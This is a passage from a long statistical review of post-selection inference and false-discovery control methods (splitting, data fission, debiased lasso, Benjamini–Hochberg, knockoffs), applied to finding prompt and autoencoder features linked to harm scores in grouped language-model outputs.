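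Large clusters are more likely to be selected by chance, though. If each of 20 irrelevant features had an independent 4% chance of selection, the chance that at least one was selected would be 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. Close copies would give a smaller figure, because they tend to be selected together or compete for one place. Still, clusters of very different sizes are unlikely to be exchangeable, and the complementary-pairs bound may not count selecting a large irrelevant cluster as an error. Philipp and colleagues described a similar problem with selectors that choose whole groups of features, and found that complex group structures made the original bound less reliable. Using tight clusters of similar size, formed without looking at the outcomes, would reduce the problem.

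Choosing features that persist across several fits does not by itself give an error bound. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* runs its lasso five times, on screened candidate lists of different lengths. It ranks features by their median position across these fits, and the researchers then choose by hand among the high-ranking ones. This helps find features whose ranking does not depend on the length of the candidate list. But every fit uses the same texts, so a feature that looks important by chance in those texts can rank highly in all five. The procedure does not compare fits on independent halves of the data, which could expose the coincidence, and it has no fixed selection threshold from which to calculate how many such features to expect.

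## Tests and confidence intervals after selection

Stability selection gives the developer a list of features and limits the expected number of mistakes, but it gives no p-value or confidence interval for any one feature. If the developer then fits an ordinary mixed model to the selected features, its p-values will be too small, as they are when the developer screens candidates on the outcomes. Post-selection inference provides tests and intervals that remain valid even though the same study chose which features to test.

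D'Alessandro and Thoresen (2025), in *Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models*, measured the problem in a simulation with six features, three of them relevant, and 20 groups of five observations. They selected features with a lasso, tested the selected ones with an ordinary mixed model, and corrected the p-values so that the family-wise error rate should have been at most 5%. The actual rate was 9.2%, even though only three irrelevant features could be selected.

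### Two possible targets

Before choosing a method, the developer has to decide which coefficient the interval should cover. Suppose one standardised feature has a true coefficient of 0.20, and a second feature is a noisy copy of it, with a correlation of 0.9. In the full model, with all 500 features, the copy's coefficient is zero. If the lasso keeps the copy and drops the original, the copy's coefficient in the selected model is 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18, because the copy is correlated with the omitted original.

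An interval from 0.05 to 0.31 would be correct for the selected model but wrong for the full one. The copy is a false discovery if we adjust for all the other features, but a genuine finding if we adjust only for the other selected features. A method with a perfect error guarantee for the selected model could therefore report the copy every time.

*Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models* (Lei, Zhang and Cao, 2026) works through a similar case, in which one feature affects where people start and another affects how fast they change, but the selection procedure assigns each feature to the wrong role. The full-model coefficients for the two selected terms are zero, while the selected-model coefficients are 0.79 and 1.14. The paper interprets the nonzero values as the coefficients of the combination of selected terms that best approximates the average outcome, not as biased estimates of the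 true coefficients.

The two targets are the same if the selected set contains every relevant feature, which is called the screening property. The developer cannot rely on this property because the feature effects are too weak.

One argument for the selected-model target, which D'Alessandro and Thoresen take from Berk and colleagues, is that the full model deserves no special status. No study measures everything relevant, so the full model contains only the features someone happened to collect. The selected-model target, however, depends on chance. A second sample of the same traffic could lead to a different selected set, and the developer would then be estimating a different quantity under the same feature's name.

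The selected-model coefficient is the useful one for a monitoring rule that will use only the selected features. The full-model coefficient is better for deciding which of two overlapping features to test in an experiment, although the data may not be enough to separate the two features.

### Splitting by group

The simplest valid method is to select features on one part of the data and test them on the rest. Any selection procedure works, including a person picking features by reading responses, as long as nobody looks at the outcomes in the second part before the features are chosen. The resulting tests apply to the selected model.

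As in stability selection, the developer must keep each prompt family in one part, because responses from the same family share its deviation b. If a family were split between the parts, fitting a mixed model to the second part would not make that part independent of the first.

Suppose that all 490 irrelevant features are constant within families, that the intraclass correlation is 0.2, and that the developer keeps features that pass a 5% test in the first part. About 24.5 irrelevant features would pass. If the developer assigns whole families to each part, about 1.2 of these features would also pass a 5% test in the second part. If the developer splits families between the parts, about eight would. A Bonferroni correction for 30 selected features would reduce the expected number of false discoveries to 0.04 with whole families, but only to about 0.6 with split families.

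Splitting leaves each part with only half of the families, so standard errors are about 1.4 times as large. A different random split can also produce a different list, and choosing the split with the most attractive results would be another round of selection. A developer could instead combine p-values from many splits, but D'Alessandro and Thoresen point out that the combined p-values are valid for full-model coefficients only if the selected models include all the relevant features.

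### Conditioning on the selection

A developer can also use all the data both to select features and to test them, then correct the tests for the selection. Suppose a feature's estimate has a standard error of 0.10, and the developer selects the feature only if the estimate is at least 0.196 from zero. If the estimate is 0.25, an ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.012. But an irrelevant feature would be selected in only 5% of samples, and in about a quarter of those (0.012 / 0.05) its estimate would be at least 0.25 from zero. The p-value conditional on selection is therefore about 0.25, so the evidence is weak. An estimate of 0.35 would still be significant, with a conditional p-value of about 0.009.

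With a lasso in a mixed model, the condition for selection is much more complicated than a single threshold. Rügamer, Baumann and Greven (2020), in *Selective Inference for Additive and Linear Mixed Models*, find it by simulation. For each selected feature, their method works roughly as follows:

1. Separate the list of harm scores into the part that determines this feature's estimate and the part that does not.
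2. Draw a new estimate from the distribution it would have if the true coefficient were zero.
3. Rebuild the scores with the new estimate, leaving the other part unchanged.
4. Run the selection procedure again on the rebuilt scores, and keep the draw only if it selects exactly the same set.
5. Compare the real estimate with the draws that remain.

If the observed estimate is far from zero, values drawn around zero may never lead to the same selection. Rügamer and Baumann's team therefore draws values near the observed estimate and reweights them.

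The method works for any deterministic selection rule that a computer can rerun on new scores. It would not work if a developer chose features by reading responses. It also assumes normally distributed scores with known variances and covariances. In practice the analyst has to estimate these, and the tests remained valid with estimated values in Rügamer and colleagues' simulations.

Step 4 is the practical weakness, because the method discards most of the draws when small changes in the scores change the selected set. Even if each of 500 features independently had a 99% chance of being treated the same way in a new draw, only 0.7% of draws would reproduce the whole set.

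Claeskens, Reluga and Sperlich (2021), in *Post-selection inference for linear mixed model parameters*, construct confidence intervals for use after selection by the conditional Akaike information criterion. Like BIC, this criterion rewards fit and penalises complexity, but it measures how well a model predicts for the groups already in the data, so the random effects count towards both fit and complexity. It selects one model over another when certain quadratic inequalities hold. Their method draws from a normal distribution restricted to the region where all of these inequalities hold, and takes the confidence limits from those draws.

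The method also gives intervals for combinations of fixed and random effects, such as the expected harm score of a particular prompt family. In Claeskens and colleagues' simulations, ordinary intervals that ignored selection did surprisingly well for these combinations, but not for feature coefficients. Selection may therefore be less of a problem for a developer who only wants to rank existing families than for one who wants to explain the ranking. But the theory covers only a small number of features, and the number of inequalities grows exponentially with the number of features if every subset is a possible model.

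### Data fission

Lei and Zhang's own method, data fission, splits the information in each score instead of splitting the families. If y is the list of scores and V its matrix of variances and covariances, the analyst generates random noise w from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same matrix V, then makes two new lists:

y + τw for selection, and y − w/τ for testing.

The covariance between the two lists is V − V = 0, because the shared scores contribute V and the noise contributes −V. For normal variables, zero covariance means independence. The developer can therefore use the first list to select features in any way and fit an ordinary mixed model to the second. As with splitting, the intervals are for the selected model.

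The number τ sets how the information is divided between selection and testing. Selection gets a share of 1/(1 + τ²) and testing gets the rest. At τ = 0.5, selection gets 80% and testing 20%. At τ = 1, each stage gets half, so data fission gives standard errors about 1.4 times those from the full data, as does splitting the data in half.

The advantage of fission over splitting is that every family appears in both stages. If only three families use a rare setting, splitting could put all three in the same half. Fitting a model to half as many families also makes estimates somewhat less precise when the model has many features. With 20 selected features that are constant within families, intervals from 100 of the 200 families would be about 6% longer than intervals from fission. The difference would be smaller with more families or fewer selected features.

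Lei and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with 200 to 1,000 people and 100 to 500 features, using a neural network and a decision tree to select features. Intervals from both fission and splitting by person had close to the intended 95% coverage, but fission generally selected features more accurately and gave shorter intervals. When effects were weak, ordinary intervals computed from the same scores used for selection had coverage far below 95%, and adding more people did not fix this. In real data on the mathematics scores of 1,309 American school students, the neural network selected four of 51 background characteristics with fission and two with splitting, although nobody knows which characteristics are relevant.

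In practice V is unknown, and estimating it from the same scores makes the two lists slightly dependent. Lei and Zhang proved that the effect disappears in large samples if the analyst estimates V from a small, randomly chosen subset of people. They assumed that the number of selected features stays bounded as the data grow. The simulations estimated V from everyone, and the intervals still worked.

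### Testing every feature in the full model

A developer with 500 features and 4,000 responses may not need selection. An ordinary mixed model can include all 500 features, and its p-values are valid because nobody chose which features to test. A Bonferroni correction for 500 tests then limits the family-wise error rate for the full model's coefficients.

The loss of precision is small for features that vary freely within families, because estimating 500 coefficients from 4,000 responses makes the standard errors only about 7% larger. The loss is much larger for features that are constant within families. With 150 such features and 200 families, their standard errors would roughly double, and with more than 200 such features the model could not be fitted. The model also could not be fitted with the 4,096 features of a modest autoencoder.

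Kramlinger, Schneider and Krivobokova (2022), in *Uniformly valid inference based on the Lasso in linear mixed models*, also construct confidence regions for full-model coefficients, but start from the lasso's estimates. The errors in these estimates depend on the true coefficients, which are unknown. Coverage is lowest when all the coefficients are far from zero, and there the lasso's bias depends only on their signs. The method therefore checks every combination of signs and makes the region large enough for the worst one. "Uniformly valid" means that the coverage then holds whatever the true coefficients are, including small ones that the lasso sometimes selects and sometimes drops.

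In simulations with two features and 20 groups of 20, coverage was between 93.4% and 95.8% for the least favourable signs. It was close to 100% when a coefficient was zero, so the regions are too wide for features with no effect, which make up most of the developer's list. Kramlinger and colleagues also applied the method to lake acidity in the northeastern United States. The interval for the effect of elevation was almost the same length as one from an ordinary mixed model, but further from zero.

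They acknowledge that fitting all the features without selection always gives smaller confidence sets. Their method also works only when there are fewer features than observations, and in that case the ordinary model can be fitted anyway. It is mainly useful to someone committed to reporting the lasso's estimates. With 500 features, there would be 2⁵⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰) sign combinations to check.

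### The debiased lasso

When there are more features than observations, the developer needs some penalty to fit the full model. The debiased lasso fits a lasso and then removes most of the shrinkage from each coefficient. *Inference for high-dimensional linear mixed-effects models* (Li, Cai and Li, 2019) adapted it to grouped data.

Their method first adjusts the scores and features for the families by subtracting a fraction of each family's average, as the mixed-model lasso does. It does not estimate the variances to find that fraction. The analyst chooses a number a to stand in for the ratio σ_b² / σ_e², which in the constructed example is 0.25. The method then fits a lasso to the adjusted data and corrects the coefficient of feature j:

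corrected β_j = lasso β_j + (w_j · r) / (w_j · x_j)

Here r is the list of the lasso's prediction errors, x_j is the list of the feature's values, and w_j is what remains of x_j after a second lasso predicts it from the other features. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

Suppose a single standardised feature has an ordinary estimate of 0.20, and the lasso shrinks it to 0.10. The prediction errors then still contain 0.10 times the feature. The correction adds this 0.10 back to the lasso estimate, which gives 0.20. When there are many features, using w_j instead of x_j keeps the correction from picking up what the lasso missed about the other features.

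The corrected estimate is approximately normal, so the usual interval applies. Its variance is

Σ (w_j · r within one family)² / (w_j · x_j)²

where the sum runs over families. Adding up the errors within each family before squaring allows for their correlation without estimating σ_b². Every feature gets a p-value, including those that the lasso set to zero, so the developer corrects for all the candidates and not only the selected ones. Reporting only the significant estimates would still exaggerate their size, as in the first section's example.

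The theory requires (s log p)² to be much smaller than the effective sample size, where s is the number of relevant features and p is the number of candidates. For the developer, (10 × log 500)² is about 3,860 and the effective sample size is about 3,830, so the condition fails if we take it literally. The condition may be stricter than necessary. In Li and colleagues' simulations, (s log p)² was about 813 and the effective sample size was at most 144, but 95% intervals still had 92–98% coverage.

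In the same simulations, with groups of four and two random effects, ignoring the groups when fitting (by setting a to zero) gave intervals with good coverage but about twice the standard error. Setting a much too high reduced coverage to 89% for one of the coefficients. On real data from 1,814 mice in 523 cages, with 10,346 genetic variants, the method linked 13 variants and sex to body mass index at a false discovery rate of 5%. Without a random effect for the cage, only sex was significant. Having more findings does not prove that they are right, but some of the 13 variants are in or near genes with known links to body weight or growth.

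In *Fixed effects testing in high-dimensional linear mixed models*, Bradic, Claeskens and Gueuning (2017) use a related method to test one coefficient at a time. To test whether a feature's coefficient is zero, they predict the outcome and the feature separately, each from all the other features. If the coefficient is zero, the errors of the two predictions should be uncorrelated. The test needs only one of the two prediction models to be accurate. It can therefore control false positives even if hundreds of features each affect harm slightly, as long as the tested feature is related to only a few others. Like Li and Cai's method, it does not need good estimates of the random-effect variances.

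When Li and colleagues compared the two methods, both kept false positives near 5%. Their method had more power in some settings with many random effects and about the same power in others. In one setting, it detected a coefficient of 0.2 in 42% of datasets, compared with 21% for the other method.

Features that are constant within a family again violate the assumptions behind these tests. Li and Cai's theory assumes that a feature's values are independent across responses, and Bradic and colleagues assume the same of the part of the feature that the other features do not predict. A property of the template has the same value for all 20 responses in a family. The developer could average each family into a single row and test these features separately, but that would leave only 200 rows.

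### How the methods compare

D'Alessandro and Thoresen ran splitting and three of the other methods on the same simulated data. The table gives their results for six features and 20 groups of five observations each, with three relevant coefficients whose absolute values are 1 or 2.

| Method | Family-wise error rate | Power | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests, ignoring selection | 0.092 | 0.927 | 1.07 |
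| Splitting by group | 0.018 | 0.604 | 1.59 |
| Intervals after conditional AIC | 0.030 | 0.826 | 1.51 |
| Monte Carlo conditioning, lasso | 0.034 | 0.728 | 1.70 |
| Monte Carlo conditioning, stepwise | 0.008 | 0.740 | 1.97 |
| Uniformly valid lasso regions | 0.020 | 0.581 | 1.69 |

All five corrections work, and splitting is among the least powerful. The comparison is a little unfair to the lasso regions, which cover all the coefficients jointly and lose power when used for one coefficient at a time. With 50 groups instead of 20, the power of splitting rose to 0.947, but the ordinary tests, which ignore selection, still had an error rate of 0.100.

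The ranking of the methods changes as features are added. The intervals after conditional AIC took too long to compute beyond 15 features, and the lasso regions took too long beyond 30. Monte Carlo conditioning on a lasso stayed fast but lost its power. At 25 features, only 13% of draws reproduced the lasso's selection, and beyond 50 features the method found almost nothing. Its power was lowest near the penalty that BIC tends to choose, where small changes in the data most easily change which features are selected.

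Conditioning works better with backward stepwise selection, which starts with every feature and removes one at a time. At 25 features, 93% of draws reproduced its selection, and it had the highest power of the valid methods wherever it was practical to run. But its computing time rose quickly beyond 50 features, and D'Alessandro and Thoresen left it out of the simulations with 150 and 250 features.

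They also used cholesterol measurements from 200 patients in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of heart disease. They added 200 features of pure noise to the real ones (age, sex and time), so any noise feature in the results was a known mistake. They aimed for a false discovery rate of 5%.

| Method | False discovery rate | Found age | Found time | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
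| Ordinary tests, ignoring selection | 0.137 | 100% | 100% | 0.078 |
| Splitting by patient | 0.027 | 72% | 100% | 0.115 |
| Monte Carlo conditioning, lasso | 0.022 | 95% | 94% | 0.292 |

No method ever found an effect of sex. Splitting the data missed the effect of age much more often than the effect of time, which makes sense because age at the start of the study is constant for each patient, while time varies. Halving the number of patients reduces the chance of detection most for features like age, and the developer should expect the same for properties of the template.

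Conditioning on the lasso did well on the real data, unlike in the simulations, but its intervals were two and a half times as long as those from splitting. It may have done better because the real data had only two strong effects, which could have made the lasso's selection more stable. D'Alessandro and Thoresen still conclude that plain splitting is the most reliable choice with many variables. That seems right for the methods they tested, because splitting was the only valid method that stayed practical without losing most of its power in the larger simulations. They did not test the debiased lasso or Lei and Zhang's method, which came later.

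Splitting should also be compared with testing every feature without selecting any first. The next table gives a rough calculation for the developer's 500 features, assuming that they are uncorrelated and vary freely within families. Both methods limit the family-wise error rate to 5%. For splitting, the developer keeps the features that pass a 5% test in the first half of the data.

| Relevant coefficients | Found by testing all 500, out of 10 | Found by splitting, out of 10 |
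|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.40 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

Splitting the data leaves far fewer tests to correct for, but here that does not make up for using only half of the data at each stage. Splitting is easier to justify when there are thousands of features, many features that are constant within families, or near-duplicates that make every full-model coefficient imprecise. With near-duplicates, however, splitting gains power partly by changing which coefficient is tested, because a selected feature's coefficient is no longer adjusted for the near-duplicate that was dropped.

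### Yes-or-no labels

Most of these methods are for continuous scores, and some of them fail completely when the outcome is a label of harmful or harmless.

Data fission fails when harm is rare and coded as 0 or 1, because the first of its two lists reveals nearly all of the second. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful, and ignore the families. The labels have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the noise w does too. With τ = 1, the two lists, y + w and y − w, are still uncorrelated. But if the first value for a response is 1.05, the label must be 1, because a label of 0 would require noise more than ten standard deviations from zero. The noise is then 0.05 and the second value is 0.95. Testing on the second list is therefore no better than testing on the original labels. Lei and colleagues state that their method mathematically requires normally distributed noise in the outcome.

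Monte Carlo conditioning has a similar problem. It rebuilds the outcomes by shifting them along a line, which produces fractions that could not be labels. The theory for the conditional AIC intervals and the lasso regions also assumes normal outcomes.

Li and Cai's debiased lasso does not need normality, so a developer could apply it to labels coded as 0 and 1. The coefficients would then be differences in the probability of harm instead of in its log-odds. But the theory assumes that the noise is independent of the features, and these labels violate that assumption because their variance depends on the probability of harm, which depends on the features. Bradic and colleagues report that their approach extends to generalized linear mixed models, which include logistic mixed models.

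Splitting by family remains valid in principle, because it requires only independent families and a sound test in the second half. A sound test is hard to achieve when harm is rare. With 40 harmful responses in total, each half has about 20. For a feature present in half of the responses, the standard error would be about 0.45, so the estimated odds ratio would have to be at least 2.4 to pass even an uncorrected 5% test. Fitting the full logistic model would not solve the problem, because 500 features would probably be enough to separate the 40 harmful responses perfectly from the other 3,960, making the estimates infinite.

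If the judge can give a harm score as well as a label, the developer could use the score with the methods for continuous outcomes. When harm is rare, however, most scores are likely to be near the bottom of the scale and a few much higher, so their distribution would be far from the normal one that data fission and Monte Carlo conditioning require.

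## Knockoffs and other ways to limit the false discovery rate

Limiting the false discovery rate to, say, 10% is less strict than the Bonferroni correction and usually gives a longer list.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The standard method needs one p-value for each feature. With 500 features and a 10% target, the developer sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.1 × 1/500 = 0.0002, the next with 0.0004, the next with 0.0006 and so on. The developer then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and selects that feature and every feature before it. Suppose the two smallest p-values are 0.0003 and 0.00035. The first is above its limit of 0.0002, but both features are selected because the second is below its limit of 0.0004.

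The limits come from an estimate of the share of selected features that are irrelevant. If the developer selects every feature with a p-value below t, up to about 500t irrelevant features should be selected. Dividing 500t by the length of the list gives the estimate, and the procedure makes the list as long as it can while keeping the estimate at or below 10%. When the tests are independent, the false discovery rate equals this 10% target times the share of all tested features that are irrelevant. In the constructed example, the rate is 9.8%.

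The gain in power depends on how strong the effects are. When the relevant coefficients are two standard errors from zero, the procedure finds an average of about 0.6 relevant features out of ten, compared with 0.3 for Bonferroni at 5%. At four standard errors, it finds about eight, compared with about five.

### Dependent tests and invalid p-values

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee still holds under positive dependence, which roughly means that small p-values tend to occur together. Under arbitrary dependence, the bound on the false discovery rate grows by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 500 tests this factor is about 6.8, so a 10% target guarantees only that the false discovery rate is at most about 68%. Running the procedure at about 1.5% would restore the 10% guarantee but lose a lot of power.

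The developer's tests are two-sided, because a feature could raise or lower harm, and their estimates are roughly normal. For such tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can exceed its target false discovery rate when the estimates are correlated. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) proves this with a counterexample, found by the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro, in which the false discovery rate is above 1.04% at a 1% target. For about twenty years, many statisticians had believed that the procedure met its target for such tests whatever the correlations.

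That excess is tiny, but others can be larger. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, constructed cases in which a 10% target gives an actual rate of about 12.1% for two-sided tests and 15.2% for one-sided tests. The worst case is at least this bad and may be worse. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, proved an upper bound that does not grow with the number of tests if correlations fade with distance along the list of tests. With a 10% target and no relevant features, they calculate bounds between 97% and 100%, which give the developer no practical protection. The developer's features also have no natural order along which correlations would fade.

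Invalid p-values do far more damage than any of these examples of dependence. Suppose again that all 490 irrelevant features are constant within prompt families, the intraclass correlation is 0.2, and the developer ignores the families. The procedure would then select about 160 irrelevant features at a 10% target. It also cannot correct p-values that ignore selection, as the cholesterol example from D'Alessandro and Thoresen showed.

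A developer with grouped data therefore needs p-values that account for the groups, such as those from a full mixed model or the debiased lasso. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (Vesely and Andreella, 2026) describes another possible source. Its method reduces each cluster to summary statistics and uses tests based on random sign flips that are robust to mistakes in the assumed variances. The method is designed to give valid inference across many model specifications, so a developer could also use it to account for having tried several versions of the regression.

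### How knockoffs work

Knockoffs limit the false discovery rate without p-values. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the outcome. If the lasso gives a feature much more weight than its knockoff, that is evidence that the feature matters.

Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, a condition called exchangeability. If prompt length has a correlation of 0.6 with the number of questions in the prompt, for example, the knockoff of prompt length must have the same correlation with both the number of questions and the knockoff of the number of questions. Matching correlations is enough only for normally distributed features. For other features, the whole joint distribution has to match.

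With 500 features and a 10% target, the procedure has four steps:

1. Generate a knockoff of every feature without looking at the outcomes.
2. Fit a lasso to all 1,000 columns.
3. For each feature, calculate W = |coefficient of the feature| − |coefficient of its knockoff|.
4. Find the smallest positive t at which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and select the features with W ≥ t.

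The last step is called the knockoff+ threshold. If 30 features have W ≥ t and two have W ≤ −t, the ratio is (1 + 2)/30 = 0.1, so the developer can select those 30 features.

The ratio estimates the false share because the lasso has no basis for preferring an irrelevant feature to its knockoff, so an irrelevant feature's W is equally likely to be positive or negative. *Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence* (Zhang, 2026) explains that even given the sizes of all the W's and the values for the relevant features, this must hold and the signs for the irrelevant features must be independent of one another. The number of large negative W's then indicates how many irrelevant features have large positive ones.

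Knockoffs have two main versions. The original, from *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), is for linear regression and builds the copies from the observed feature values. Model-X knockoffs work with any kind of outcome, including yes-or-no labels, and any relationship between the features and the outcome, but they require knowing the joint distribution of the features, which analysts estimate in practice. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) proves that the resulting inflation of the false discovery rate is proportional to the errors in estimating each feature's distribution given the others.

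Near-duplicate features reduce power. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.95, the exchangeability condition forces their knockoffs to resemble them closely. The simplest construction gives every feature the same correlation with its knockoff, so one such pair would make that correlation at least 0.9 for all 500 features. It would then be hard for the lasso to distinguish even relevant features from their knockoffs.

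### Why short lists fail

The numerator of the knockoff+ ratio is always at least one, so with nine selected features the ratio is at least 1/9, or 11%. Meeting a 10% target therefore requires at least ten selected features, and meeting a 5% target requires at least 20. *Treatment Effect Detection with Controlled FDR under Dependence for Large-Scale Experiments* (2021) notes that results can be unstable when the number of selections is close to this minimum.

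Suppose that only five features matter and the method works as well as it could, giving those five the largest W's. Meeting the threshold still requires five more positive values before the first negative one. The next five features are irrelevant, so the chance of this is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. (Longer lists that include a negative value add almost nothing to this chance.) The method would return an empty list about 97% of the time. In the other 3%, at least half of the list would be false. The false discovery rate would still be below 2%, because it averages over all the lists, including the empty ones, which contain no false discoveries.

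The constructed example has ten relevant features, just enough for knockoffs to select anything. If nine of them had the largest W's and the tenth ranked among the irrelevant features, the chance of selecting anything would be about a half. With coefficients only two standard errors from zero, even nine would almost never rank that high. Benjamini–Hochberg has no minimum number of selections and can select a single feature with a p-value of 0.0002.

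Raising the target to 20% would reduce the minimum to five, but a developer who does so after seeing an empty list loses the guarantee. Fischer and Sechidis (2025), in *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values*, avoid this problem by converting the knockoff results into e-values, which allow the analyst to change the target after seeing the results. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most one when there is no real effect.

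Knockoffs are also random, so a second set can produce a different list of selected features. *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) uses e-values to combine the results from several sets and reduce this variation.

### Knockoffs on autoencoder features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied model-X knockoffs to the internal features of a language model, Pythia-70M. The outcome was sentiment rather than harm. Enkhbayar kept the 512 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features with the highest average activation, recorded their activations on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and calculated W with a logistic lasso. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the threshold for W was 0.158, and the method selected 129 features.

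Choosing the 512 features by their activation is legitimate because it does not use the labels, but it discards more than 98% of the candidates, including most of the rarely active ones. Those could be the features that matter most for harmful outputs.

The guarantee is doubtful because the knockoffs came from a normal distribution fitted to the activations. They therefore depend on an assumption of normality, although Enkhbayar states that the guarantee makes none. The feature with the third-largest W was zero on 94.8% of the sentences, while a normal knockoff is almost never exactly zero. Swapping the feature with its knockoff would visibly change the data, so the exchangeability condition fails.

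This failure could create false discoveries. Suppose sentiment depends on a combination of two features, and a third feature is active only when both of them are. The third feature adds nothing once the first two are known, but a lasso with no term for the combination would still give it weight. A valid knockoff would reproduce the third feature's relationship to the other two, so the lasso would be equally likely to give more weight to the feature or to its knockoff. A knockoff drawn from a normal distribution reproduces only the correlations, so the lasso would tend to give more weight to the real feature. How often this happens in Pythia is unknown. Enkhbayar could measure it by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a few chosen features, and counting the false selections.

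The reported accuracy of 77.4% is weak support because it was measured on the same sentences used to fit the classifier. Enkhbayar says in one place that this classifier used only the selected features, and in another that it used all 512 features and their knockoffs. Ordinary least squares on 1,024 columns of noise would correctly classify about 72% of 4,096 training sentences split evenly between two classes. The lasso's penalty would lower that figure, but only accuracy on new sentences would show how well the features predict.

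Enkhbayar also reports that the average W of the selected features was 5.4 times the average absolute value of W among the rest. This ratio is always above one because the method selects the features with the largest W. If all the W's were normally distributed noise and the method kept the top quarter, the ratio would be about 2.

The paper concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. But failing to reach the threshold is not evidence that a feature is noise, and judging by the paper's own numbers, some of the 383 features left out seem to be relevant. W was positive for 332 features and negative or zero for 180. If irrelevant features were equally likely to have positive or negative W's, the surplus of 152 positive values would have to come from relevant features. That estimate has a standard error of about 19, so it does not prove that there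 were more relevant features than the 129 selected, but it doesn't support the claim that the rest are noise. Enkhbayar also interprets the features with the most negative W's as misleading, although under this method irrelevant features are expected to produce negative values by chance.

The guarantee limits the average proportion of false positives over repeated studies. The proportion in any one list can be higher, so the guarantee also doesn't support the statement that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". Features within the list also differ in how likely they are to be false positives. One with a W of 1.55 is presumably less likely to be false than one that barely passed at 0.158. *Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null* (2026) raises this as a concern about knockoffs and instead estimates the chance of error for individual discoveries.

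### Why knockoffs do not carry over to grouped data

D'Alessandro and Thoresen point out that knockoffs and related methods typically assume independent observations, which makes them unsuitable for the data that mixed models describe. They leave extending the methods to such data for future research.

The problem is easiest to see with a property of the prompt template, which has the same value for all 20 responses in a family. Such a property can correlate by chance with the families' unexplained tendencies to provoke harm. Standard software generates knockoffs one row at a time, so the property's knockoff would have 20 different values in each family. These would average out within the family, making the knockoff's chance association with harm much smaller. Even an irrelevant property would therefore tend to score higher than its knockoff.

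Suppose all 490 irrelevant features are of this kind and independent, the intraclass correlation is 0.2, and the developer calculates W from separate regressions for each feature and each knockoff. W would be positive for about 73% of the irrelevant features instead of 50%. The imbalance is greater among large values, and with a 10% target for the false discovery rate, the threshold would select about 175 irrelevant features. Benjamini–Hochberg with uncorrected p-values does about as badly.

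With a continuous harm score, a developer could first adjust the data as the mixed-model lasso does, to remove the correlation within families. If the variances were known and the errors normal, the adjusted rows would have independent errors and the original knockoffs would be valid. This follows from the algebra, but someone would need to check how well the approach works with estimated variances. It would fail with more than 200 features that are constant within families, because there are only 200 families to distinguish them. It would also not suit yes-or-no labels, whose errors are not normal.

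To use model-X knockoffs, the developer would have to treat each family as one observation. A template property would get one knockoff value per family, and the knockoffs of other features would have to reproduce how their values vary within the family. With only 200 families, estimating the joint distribution of 500 features across a family's 20 responses would be very difficult without strong assumptions.

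### Mirror statistics

Data splitting offers a way to get the coin-flip property without modelling the features. The analyst estimates each coefficient twice, on two separate parts of the data, and combines the estimates a and b into a mirror statistic. *False Discovery Rate Control via Bayesian Mirror Statistic* (2025) gives a common form:

M = |a + b| − |a − b|

M equals twice the smaller of the two absolute values, with a plus sign if the estimates agree in direction and a minus sign if they disagree. Estimates of 0.30 and 0.25 give 0.50, while estimates of 0.10 and −0.12 give −0.20. For an irrelevant feature, agreement and disagreement should be equally likely, so the developer can apply the same threshold to M as to W.

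This approach suits grouped data better than knockoffs do, because the developer can put whole families in each half. Splitting single responses at random would fail for the same reason as in stability selection. With that split, the two estimates for an irrelevant feature that is constant within families would agree in direction about 75% of the time.

But splitting by family does not make the mirror statistics of different features independent. Zhang shows that this dependence can matter even when the correlations are small. If no feature is relevant and every pair of normally distributed scores has the same positive correlation, the false discovery rate tends to 50% as features are added. In simulations with a correlation of 0.1 and a 10% target, the rate was 10.0% with 200 features and 15.2% with 1,000. No stricter formula based on the same two counts can fix this for every kind of dependence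 without preventing all discoveries. Valid knockoffs avoid the problem because their construction makes the signs independent.

Other methods create two versions of a feature instead of splitting the rows. The Gaussian mirror, described in *Controlling the false discovery rate in high-dimensional linear models using model-X knockoffs* (2025), replaces one feature at a time with two noisy versions and compares their coefficients. *One-at-a-time knockoffs* (2025) has more power than standard knockoffs, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of many features and observations and when the W's are weakly dependent.

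### Importance measures for any model

A regression can miss a feature that matters only in combination with others. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (Wen, Ren and Zou, 2026) presents a method that works with any prediction model, such as a neural network. The method trains the model on part of the data, replaces one feature with a constant in the rest, and measures how much worse the predictions become. If the feature is irrelevant, the expected change is zero.

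They measure the original error and the error after replacement on different rows, and draw a new random split for each feature. Using the same split for all features would make the estimates for irrelevant features almost identical, so they would all be positive or all be negative.

Wen and colleagues' threshold omits the 1 in the numerator, so their method could return a list of only five features. But if no feature were relevant, the largest estimate in absolute value would be positive about half of the time, and the method would then select at least one false feature, so the false discovery rate would be at least 50%. Their guarantee does not cover this case because it applies to large samples with enough relevant features. They also assume independent rows, so a developer would have to split by family throughout and check in simulations that the method still works.

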